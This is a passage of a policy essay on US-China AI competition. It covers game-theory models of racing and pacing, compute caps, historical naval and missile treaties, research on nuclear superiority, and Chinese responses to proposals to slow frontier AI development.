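Fudenberg and Koh show why by letting the firms develop models in secret and reveal them only after a delay. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can race unnoticed for the length of the delay and keep the lead it gains. At low hazards pacing is impossible even without a delay, and at high hazards it survives any delay. In between, it survives only delays up to a maximum length. With the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant above the threshold, their formulas allow a delay four times as long at a hazard of 0.8 as at 0.6, and seven times as long at 0.9. Rivals that fear a disaster less therefore need to find out sooner what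 is happening inside each other's laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators who work inside companies, such as those from METR, a group that tests AI models.

### What a cap does to a sprint

All these results depend on how much a developer can gain by sprinting, and a cap could reduce that. The formula for the leader's safety is easy to adapt. Suppose that giving up all precautions raises a team's score by k instead of 1. The second team can then win only by going below s − Δ/k, and the leader's safety becomes

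s = min(1, Δ/(ke)).

Halving the gain from a shortcut has the same effect as doubling the gap. But a cap may also change the gap, as these examples with an enmity of 0.5 show.

| Effect of the cap | Gap (Δ) | Gain from a shortcut (k) | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gap stays, shortcut gains half as much | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both fall by half | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
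| Gap disappears, shortcut gains half as much | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In this model, a cap that narrows the gap makes the leader safer only if it reduces the gain from shortcuts by a larger factor than it reduces the gap.

How much a compute cap would reduce that gain depends on the shortcut. Suppose a developer uses half its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Under the square-root rule, moving all its safety compute into capability research would speed up that research by only about 5 percent, while moving its customers' compute instead would speed it up by about 38 percent. A cap on research compute would rule out both moves, but a cap on total compute would allow them. Neither cap would stop a developer from skipping tests or releasing a model early, and those shortcuts could save more time than diverting safety compute.

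A cap on research compute would also lower the top speed at which rivals can race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, lowering that speed by a quarter, from 1 to 0.75, while safety keeps advancing at 0.5, reduces the two cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. At a constant hazard of 0.6, the firms might have raced or paced before the change, but afterward racing is no longer an equilibrium. This benefit depends on the cap not slowing safety research. If it slowed that by a quarter too, the cutoffs would fall only to 0.375 and 0.75, and racing would still be possible at the same hazard.

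Reducing the prize has much the same effect as limiting the sprint. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a promise by the winner to donate part of its profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and the losers value the donations as much as a victory of their own, enmity in effect falls by half. With an initial enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. A cap that kept AI too weak to bring a decisive advantage would also reduce the prize, giving a follower less reason to gamble.

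Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the prize matters when three companies race through the dangerous stretch of development. They take 18 months, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on research compute would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 percent. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90 percent of the gap between those two risks. Racing also happens because each company bears only part of the danger it creates, and the figure falls to 65 percent on average when Gan includes the case where that cause is removed first. The inputs are illustrative, and governments might value their prize quite differently from the commercial one in this model.

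Gan also finds that parity can slow everyone down. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Parity has the opposite effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where evenly matched developers race because a small shortcut is enough to win. Parity calms a race if nobody can pull ahead. Equal limits on chips would move the United States and China part of the way toward that condition, but either country could still gain a lead with a secret algorithm.

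A fixed ratio of computing power leaves the follower less able to win by gambling, and a large enough ratio might make it give up. But if the follower expected the limits to keep it behind permanently, its enmity could rise, perhaps enough to offset its reduced ability to win by gambling. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a bargain in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares its knowledge of others. They find that when the rewards of being first are high, such rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate.

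## What happened when past arms treaties set equal or unequal limits?

Some past treaties limiting warships and missiles kept one country ahead, and others made rivals equal. These treaties are the closest thing to a test of a compute cap, although there were only a few and each lasted or collapsed for its own reasons.

### A fixed ratio at sea

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. In Washington in February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. The signatories also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

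Japan's naval staff wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, but Japan got 60. The difference mattered because planners believed an attacking fleet that had to cross an ocean needed to be about one and a half times as large as the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70 percent, slightly below that threshold, and 1.67 times at 60 percent, above it.

Japan accepted anyway, mainly because an open arms race would have been worse. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the head of Japan's delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return. The United States had 15 capital ships under construction. According to *Washington Naval Treaty*, an online encyclopedia article, Japan began the talks with 55 percent as many capital ships as the United States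 and 18 percent of US GDP. The ratio therefore gave Japan a slightly larger share than it had, and a far larger one than it could have kept in a race.

The Americans also made concessions outside the ratio. According to the history blog Naval Gazing (2018), a compromise let Japan keep its new battleship *Mutsu*. The United States gave up its right to fortify Guam, which the military history site Weapons and Warfare describes as a trade for Japan's agreement to 5:3. Without a base there, an American fleet would have had to fight some 3,000 miles from Pearl Harbor. So the United States kept its margin in tonnage but gave up much of its ability to use it against Japan.

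The ratio divided the Japanese navy from the start. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval aide, thought war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare for it as thoroughly as possible, because American industry could build almost without limit. The navy minister thought that same industrial strength was a reason to avoid war.

Meanwhile, the main navies competed in ships that the treaty didn't limit. They all built large cruisers. Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons didn't count toward the limits, and Japan designed one to stay under that weight. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, covered most of these ships. It gave Japan just under 70 percent of the American tonnage in the smaller classes combined, and equality in submarines, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted it over the objections of the naval staff. An ultranationalist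 shot him that November, and he died the following year.

By 1934 the treaty's opponents controlled Japan's navy. Japan demanded a common upper limit for all three countries, and the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits on its fleet lapsed at the end of 1936.

Japan resented its lower limit, which gave the navy's hardliners a grievance that other Japanese people understood, but that resentment may not be why the ratio ended. The ratio held for 14 years, and by the time it ended Japan had seized Manchuria and left the League of Nations. A government with those ambitions might have abandoned an equal limit too, and it would have had a larger fleet when it did.

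Japan's navy resented the treaty ratio, which would have guaranteed it a fleet 60 percent as large as the American one. Leaving the treaty did not help it for long. In late 1941 the ratio was about 70 percent, which the navy had always wanted. But in 1940 Congress had voted to expand the US fleet by about 70 percent, and Japanese planners expected the ratio to fall to around 30 percent by 1944. That forecast was one reason Japan attacked in December 1941, while it still had a chance.

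### Unequal missiles, then equal ones

The first American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles favored the Soviet Union, at least on paper. The Interim Agreement of 1972, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze launchers for five years. The figures in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

| Limit under SALT I | United States | Soviet Union |
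|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes, maximum | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, maximum | 44 | 62 |

A country could reach its maximum number of tubes only by dismantling older launchers, according to an official account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The United States, for instance, could add 54 tubes by giving up 54 old land-based missiles. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones, a Soviet advantage of 38 percent.

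President Nixon accepted a lower limit on missile launchers than the Soviet Union's in the 1972 SALT I agreement because it left out most of the areas where the United States was ahead, including long-range bombers, American aircraft based near the Soviet Union, and the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun to deploy MIRVs, sets of warheads that one missile can send to separate targets, and the Soviet Union had not. Even with fewer launchers, the United States had more than twice as many long-range warheads.

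The Soviet Union was also still building submarines. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes on the agreement, put its output at eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate it could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles within five years. The United States had no comparable program and couldn't have launched a new class of submarine before 1978. The notes were meant to present the agreement favorably, but their logic is sound, because a country that wasn't going to build anyway gives up the least under a freeze. Under a freeze on compute, China would give up less, since the United States is adding AI chips much faster.

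Many senators disliked the agreement's limits. Congress approved the agreement but added an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (2021) lists equal numbers of launchers first among the main American objectives at the start of the next round of talks, SALT II. In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The Soviet Union stopped insisting that American aircraft in Europe count toward the limit, and kept its lead in very large missiles.

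Equality did little to slow the competition. The total of 2,400 was close to what each country already had. The limit of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs was far above what the Soviet Union had, because it was only starting to deploy them, and its long-range warheads roughly tripled over the next decade. The Vladivostok formula also counted a Soviet SS-18, which could carry ten warheads, the same as an American Minuteman III, which carried three. Filling the limit of 1,320 with SS-18s would allow 13,200 warheads, and filling it with Minuteman IIIs would allow 3,960.

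The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the Senate never voted on it. Large cuts came only with the START treaty of 1991, which also set equal limits but applied them to warheads and enforced them with inspections. Equal limits were not a major cause of the cuts, since the Cold War was ending. Their main benefit was political, because after 1972 an American president could hardly have got an unequal treaty through the Senate, however good the reasons for it.

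### A leader that considered a strike

None of these treaties came after an attack on a rival's program, but the United States did consider attacking China's in the early 1960s, when it had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. Despite this lead, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", one of his advisers recalled.

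*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace what followed. In 1963 Kennedy's officials sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together against the Chinese program, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused. The CIA and the Pentagon then looked at attacking without Soviet help, including a raid by commandos from Taiwan. The American military chiefs had already studied ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear strikes, and concluded that none was sure to work, according to a summary in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001).

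Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most careful analysis. He asked whether an attack would work and whether a Chinese bomb would matter enough to justify one.

His answer to the first question was discouraging. An American air raid would need many flights to be sure of destroying the sites. Taiwan's air force couldn't do it, and the United States had no agents in China who could. A 100-man sabotage team from Taiwan might seriously damage a plant but wouldn't destroy it completely. Washington might not know where all the sites were, and even a successful attack would set China back perhaps four or five years, after which it would probably have rebuilt underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

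Johnson thought that a few Chinese bombs wouldn't alter the military balance. He expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious because the United States could reach China with nuclear weapons and China couldn't reach the United States. Robert Komer, a White House aide, read an earlier version of this argument and told McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, that it weakened the case for an attack. Bundy was still drawn to the idea of attacking.

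President Johnson, who took office after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, wanted no confrontation with China, especially during an election campaign. In September 1964 his senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, but they were still interested in joint action with the Soviet Union. Moscow remained unresponsive. China tested its first bomb on 16 October, and American scientists found that it contained enriched uranium. US intelligence agencies had expected plutonium, which suggests that the planner was right to worry about missing targets.

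China didn't become more aggressive, and Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good. The American margin convinced Robert Johnson that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb, but it didn't reassure Kennedy, who saw it as something to protect.

The case gives only partial reason to hope that a leader in AI would be equally patient. Johnson's argument depended on China's first bombs being too few to threaten American superiority. If his government had believed that the first Chinese bomb would quickly lead to thousands more, as some people expect of AI that can do its own research, this argument would have failed, though the practical objections to an attack would still have held.

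### Are equals more likely to fight?

Three cases are too few to show whether equality or inequality is generally safer, so political scientists have compared hundreds of pairs of states. According to the older balance-of-power theory, equality keeps the peace because neither side can be confident of winning. A. F. K. Organski argued the opposite in 1958. In his power transition theory, a dominant country keeps order, and the danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up.

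In 1980, Organski and Jacek Kugler examined 20 cases, each a pair of leading powers over a period of years. In ten of them, the two countries were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other. Five of those ten ended in war, and none of the other ten did. However, the five wars are mostly the two world wars counted more than once, since each involved several pairs of countries. In 1992, Stuart Bremer studied a much larger set, all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, and also found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger.

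Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, accepts that pairs of countries with unequal power look more peaceful but argues that this can be misleading. Large, powerful countries have more means and more reasons to fight, so if the stronger country grows while its rival does not, the risk of conflict rises even though the pair becomes more unequal. On this view, a cap that preserved a leader's margin by limiting both countries would avoid the added risk, but a leader that widened its margin in an open race would not.

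Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, doubts that equal strength affects conflict between states. New states tend to appear in clusters, as when an empire breaks up, so neighbors often start out about equally strong and stay that way for a long time. The conditions in which they became independent also shape their disputes. Once Gibler accounts for those conditions, the relationship between equal strength and armed disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappears. He also finds no relationship between equal strength and war in that period.

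Gibler's result is a good reason not to rely on the simple correlation for the United States and China, which are neither neighbors nor new states. Power transition theory, which does concern countries like them, implies that an equal ceiling would be most dangerous when China caught up. But the theory is about dissatisfied challengers, and China might be less dissatisfied if it reached equality by agreement. No past case tests this, because no dominant power has signed a treaty to let a rival catch up with it in overall strength.

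### Does a larger arsenal win crises?

If unequal limits let the leader coerce its rival, the rival would have good reason to reject them. The closest evidence comes from confrontations between nuclear powers.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that superiority helps a country prevail in crises. He treats a crisis as a contest in taking risks. The country with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it should be willing to take greater risks, and its rival should back down first. Across 20 crises up to 2001, involving 26 opposing pairs of nuclear states, he found that the country with the larger arsenal was more likely to get what it wanted.

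*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013), published in the same journal issue, reached the opposite conclusion from different data. Sechser and Fuhrmann collected more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to change its behavior or give something up. Threats from nuclear states worked 20 percent of the time, and threats from other states more than 30 percent. They argue that this is because nuclear weapons are bad at seizing territory, and because using them for gain would bring such a backlash that few targets believe the threat.

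Sechser and Fuhrmann also reexamined Kroenig's 20 crises and noted that the country with more weapons won only ten, no better than a coin flip. That comparison is unfair to Kroenig because a crisis can end without a winner, as eight did in Sechser and Fuhrmann's own table. The side with fewer weapons won two outright and shared the win in a third, the Suez crisis of 1956. So the side with more weapons won more often, but its extra weapons may not have been the reason.

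Kroenig replied that the other data set must also be flawed, because almost nothing in it predicts whether a threat succeeds. Some results even suggest that military weakness helps a country make threats, which he finds absurd.

Kroenig's own result is fragile too. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, found that a coding error had made it look more certain than it was. In the original analysis, a relationship that strong would appear by chance about 0.3 percent of the time if superiority made no difference. Fixing the error and adjusting for the small number of cases raised the figure to 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold. In their analysis, states with a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, were more likely to win. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises, and that applies to their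 own finding as well.

In work with Abby Fanlo, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023), Lauren Sukin tried every possible threshold for how large a nuclear advantage must be to count as superiority. Superiority seems to help if one extra weapon is enough to count, but the benefit disappears if a country needs at least twice as many weapons as its rival. In crises where one side had at least 18 times as many, the weaker side deterred its rival 82 percent of the time.

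Their explanation is that a much weaker country is often fighting for survival and will take more risks than a strong one with less at stake. This fits the American experience with North Korea. But very few crises have involved such lopsided arsenals, so the 82 percent could easily reflect the particular disputes behind them.

A further problem with nearly all of this research is that countries choose which crises to enter. A weak country that expected to lose would give way early, and its retreat would never appear in the data. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that the countries left in a crisis are therefore about equally determined, whatever their arsenals. They count only ten nuclear threats since 1945 meant to force a change, and put the success rate at 30 percent. They argue that a large advantage should help most when the threat surprises the target, as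 it did Japan in 1945.

*Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* found that having a larger arsenal than a nuclear-armed rival did not make the rival less likely to start a crisis. This is evidence against the view that superiority works mainly by deterring rivals from starting crises.

These studies suggest that numerical superiority has mattered less than its supporters or opponents expected. If a lead in AI worked the same way, a follower could accept a smaller limit without much danger, and a leader would gain little by insisting on a larger one.

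### How chips differ from missiles

Inequality in nuclear weapons was tolerable because each country needed only enough of them that some would survive an attack and do unacceptable damage in return. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* calls this standard sufficiency. In 1972 both superpowers were well past that point, so a difference of several hundred launchers changed very little.

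Nobody knows of an equivalent for AI, a modest amount of compute that would keep a country safe however much its rival had. A country with weaker AI would rely on its nuclear weapons for protection, and Chinese leaders could tolerate a lower compute limit as long as they trusted theirs. If they came to think that American AI could find their submarines or stop their missiles, the same limit would be much harder to accept. MAIM is meant to provide the missing protection through the threat of sabotage, but a country can't hold sabotage in reserve as reliably as it can hold missiles on submarines.

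Counting is another difference. SALT I worked without inspectors because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, and each country promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Negotiators limited launchers partly because satellites could see them. The American delegation also wanted to ban mobile land-based missiles, which were hard to track. When it couldn't get agreement, it declared on its own that deploying them would be inconsistent with the aims of the deal.

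Satellites can find a large data center but can't show how many chips are in it or what the chips are doing. Chips are also much easier to hide than silos. A compute cap would therefore need inspectors from the start, while the superpowers had 15 years to get used to limits before they let inspectors in.

Missiles improved under a cap on their numbers, and AI would also improve under a cap on computing power. MIRVs let each side add warheads without adding launchers, much as better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips. But MIRVs took years to develop, test and install, and the Soviet Union could watch American tests. A better training method can spread through a company's data centers in days, and a rival may learn of it only when a new model appears.

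The old treaties also left rivals time to respond. Japan had to give two years' notice before it could exceed its limits, and a battleship took several more years to build, so the United States had plenty of warning. If a country gave two years' notice before leaving a compute cap and resuming research at full speed, its rival would have more warning time than the present American lead of six to nine months, but a country that broke the cap in secret would give no warning.

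## Would the power that is behind accept staying behind?

A margin makes an agreement safer only if the follower signs it and keeps to it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling, so that China agrees to a deal in which both countries slow down.

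Whether a follower should refuse depends on what it could get by racing. Suppose a race would leave China with a share r of the influence that advanced AI brings, and a cap that preserved the American margin would leave it with a share c. With the risks from Gan's game, 10 percent under mutual restraint and 40 percent in a race, and nothing left for China after a catastrophe, it does better to sign when

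0.9c > 0.6r,

so it should accept any share above two thirds of what it expects from racing. If it expected 30 percent from a race, it would sign for anything over 20. A government that thought racing no more dangerous than restraint would hold out for the full 30.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. The calculation supports their conclusion as long as Beijing takes the danger seriously and the cap leaves it not much worse off than a race would. Even then, Beijing might sign and later leave. In Gan's game, an agreement between countries with unequal stakes breaks down sooner, and Japan left the naval treaties once opponents of its lower limit controlled its navy.

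Goldstein and Salib's objection is to permanent inferiority, which leaves room for a lead that lasts a few years.

### How China answered the calls to slow down

Chinese officials have said little about whether they would accept a lower limit, because nobody has formally proposed one. Their closest response came on 14 September, two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would serve no one's interest, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

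Guo had been sharper in April, when Washington accused China over the intellectual property of American AI companies. CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026) reports that he called the accusations "utterly groundless".

Chinese state media attacked Amodei's essay. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes a Global Times editorial that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Beijing Daily used much the same phrase in the headline of *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026).

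Amodei would slow down only as far as the lead of the United States and its allies allows, which gave Chinese readers something to object to. Guancha's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026) reported that he also wants strict verification in case China fails to slow down.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, accepts that Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the risk. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), Hu calls the risk of losing control imminent. But he thinks Amodei also wants to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI, citing the demands for tighter limits on chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation. Hu says the dangerous systems are inside American laboratories, and that Chinese models are about as good as the best American ones or only three to six months behind. A government that shared his view would expect to do well in a race and see less danger in one, so it would demand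 a large share before signing.

Li Yuhua is more worried about the mechanisms of an agreement. Li's essay, carried in Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), compares the American proposal to the Hongmen banquet, a feast at which the host's adviser planned to have the guest killed. If China joins, model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification could turn American industry standards into international rules that limit how far China can catch up. If it stays out, others can accuse it of shirking its responsibility for AI safety.

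Other experts doubt that anyone means to slow down. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the Global Times that every company wants the others to slow down while it keeps going (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Huang Jingyang of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, expects some cooperation, but only if it is voluntary. In an October interview with the journal *文化纵横*, he argued that verification is difficult and touches on technological sovereignty. He thinks the two countries could still notify each other of malicious use and unusual incidents, and let their scientists meet.

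These are newspaper columns and interviews, some written to rally Chinese readers, so they are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept in a private negotiation. But they object much more to the terms on which China would have to slow down than to slowing down itself, which fits Goldstein and Salib's prediction. An agreement that began by guaranteeing the American lead would confirm what Hu and Li already believe.

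China may not be racing the way many Americans assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to start racing if the idea of an AI race takes hold.

### What the two governments have settled

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the United States and China could discuss AI because the United States was ahead. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the columnist Mark Beall made a similar case as Trump met Xi in Beijing, and noted that Bessent had named weaponization and runaway AI as risks for the leaders to discuss. Beall also wrote that when he told a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

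By September, American leaders were defending the lead. Trump played down calls for the government to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Bessent wanted companies to answer for what they built, but he also said staying ahead was important. In a column on 13 September, Hu wrote that Bessent had twice said there would be no tomorrow for the United States if China won. Statements like these make it hard for Beijing to believe that Washington would ever let it catch up.

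*Before parity*, an essay published in China Books Review shortly before the May summit, draws a different lesson from the Cold War. It argues that a credible conversation about controlling AI won't be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities, as the Soviet Union eventually did. Until then, it argues, the United States should not exploit its advantage and should use its lead to set norms. On this view, a lead can produce a promise not to attack power grids, but probably not a cap on computing power.

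The talks so far fit that expectation. CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed in May to open a dialogue between the two governments on AI. Before they met again in Washington on 24 September, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to use the dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

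The September summit launched the dialogue but left technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The two governments also discussed a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents. Mills's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites the White House as saying the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

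China's account stressed equal standing. In Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi asks for "moderate competition" and a spirit of equality in trade. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) reports that the leaders want their countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other". China's leaders would find it difficult to present a cap at nine to one at home as an agreement between equals.

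Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. Voice of America reported that Bessent told reporters the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has announced an agreement on a cap, inspections or the size of the American lead.

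### What throttling could achieve

Throttling would work by lowering what China can expect if it refuses a deal. The most direct target is its supply of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. If losing them reduced the share China expects from a race to 20 percent, down from 30, the cap it would accept would fall from 20 percent to about 13.

A threat of this kind also needs a promise to withdraw it if the other side agrees. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China to help with safety while restricting its access to compute. Amodei's plan is open to that objection, because he would keep the controls while the two countries coordinate. If China expects the controls whether or not it signs, they give it no reason to sign. For Goldstein and Salib's threat to work, the United States would have to be willing to withdraw it, which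 would mean giving up part of the policy that produces its compute lead.

Current policy is unsettled, which makes both the threat and the promise less credible. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between trading the controls away in deals with China and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between. Jenkins (2026), in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity*, thinks relaxing the controls gives a competitor the tools to catch up. Some sales could help Washington bargain, though, because it can't threaten to cut off chips that China doesn't buy.

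Restricting trade more broadly would hurt China more, but it would also cost the United States more. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) puts the cost of a sharp break with the Chinese economy at more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years. China can also retaliate. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months, and that American officials were already complaining about short deliveries of rare earths, minerals that electronics makers need.

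The threat may also weaken with use. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese companies adapted to earlier restrictions by building models that need less compute and improving their software. Huawei makes so few chips that losing American ones would still hurt China for some years. But Beijing could respond by spending more on its own factories and waiting. In the meantime, throttling would widen the gap in compute and strengthen the motive for sabotage.

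### Offers that could make lagging tolerable

The leader could instead compensate the follower for accepting second place. But most compensation is either easy for the leader to withdraw, so the follower can't rely on it, or impossible to withdraw, so the leader loses a way to punish cheating.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which China threatens war, the United States agrees to slow down, and China may also receive the previous generation of American models. Those models would be valuable to a country two years behind, but China is six to nine months behind, so they would help it only if they were better than what it could build in the same time.

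The United States could never take back the files of a trained model once it handed them over, and Chinese developers could build on them. It could cut off access through a website at any time, but that access would open a channel for distillation. *Before parity* proposes a narrower arrangement for Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's engineers would use it to test the code of selected Chinese companies, with a limit on use. The United States would give up little except the chance to exploit the flaws they found. But the companies would have to show their code to American engineers, and many would probably refuse.

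Paying China to accept its position would be simpler. The United States could give China part of the economic gains from AI, or lower tariffs and lift some chip controls, in yearly installments that continue while inspectors find no violations. China could answer a missed payment by resuming research, so each side would have something to lose. This works while China can still retaliate effectively. Once the United States had a decisive advantage, nobody could force it to keep paying, and a subsidy that a rival can stop won't reassure a government that fears domination.

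Inspection rights deal with that fear more directly. In the same scenario, monitoring falls mostly on the United States, because it has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and China has few. The United States gives up secrecy and risks losing its methods. This would also avoid Huang's objection about sovereignty, since Chinese laboratories would stay mostly closed. But Washington would then have to trust China's restraint, and Bessent already says he doesn't.

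Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which wouldn't require trust. One strong brake would be a veto, with the United States agreeing not to resume certain research, such as the full automation of AI development, without Chinese consent. The United States would give up the freedom to decide when AI is safe enough, and China could hold out for unrelated concessions or never consent. A narrower veto that expired once agreed safety tests were passed would limit that danger.

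Nothing yet makes such a veto binding. Engineers might one day build chips that can't do large training runs without codes from both governments. Until they do, a veto would leave China with the options it has now, racing or sabotage.

*Before parity* also proposes a rule that would apply to whichever country is ahead. When a new model passes a defined threshold, its developer would delay its release while others strengthen their defenses. China would commit to the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's. The United States would have to delay releases first, while China might never have to act on its commitment, and a developer could hide a model to avoid the wait. The rule is easier to accept than a ratio because it doesn't name a country to stay in second place.

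### A date for catching up

Setting a date to revise the limits would most directly address the concern about staying behind "permanently." The AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan describes it, already has fixed dates, with the two countries agreeing in 2029, pausing in 2035 and restarting in 2040. An agreement could use dates like these to change the limits in stages.

Suppose the compute limits start at nine to one and move to parity in equal proportional steps over ten years. China's limit would grow by about 25 percent a year relative to the American one, and after five years the ratio would be three to one. If both countries had stopped capability research with the United States six months ahead, and neither copied the other, the American response window would shrink from 18 months to about 10 in year five. It would fall below the 6.9 months required in Gan's game in the ninth year.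 Giving up its margin slowly would give the United States most of a decade to learn whether China keeps its word and to make inspections cheaper.

The default if talks fail matters more than the date when the limits are due to change. If the old limits continue until both sides agree on new ones, the leader can keep its advantage by refusing. If all limits lapse, both countries will prepare to race as the date approaches. A schedule that raises the follower's limit automatically avoids both problems, because the leader has to break the agreement openly to stop it. To enforce the schedule physically, the United States could send chips each year to a third country, which would release them when the date came and the inspectors reported no violations.

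The schedule still can't protect the follower from a leader that gains a decisive advantage before the date. The American lead would be greatest in the early years, so China would probably want inspections or a veto during that time.

### The fear of being overtaken

A follower that catches up may go on to take the lead. Hu thinks China already has healthier foundations for AI than the United States, with ample electricity and wider use of the technology across its economy. If he is right, equal access to chips could put China ahead and make the United States the follower. Effective Altruism Forum user alesziegler suggests in *alesziegler's quick takes* that the United States is as unlikely as China to accept a subordinate position. An agreement that swapped their places would be no more stable than one that preserved the present order.

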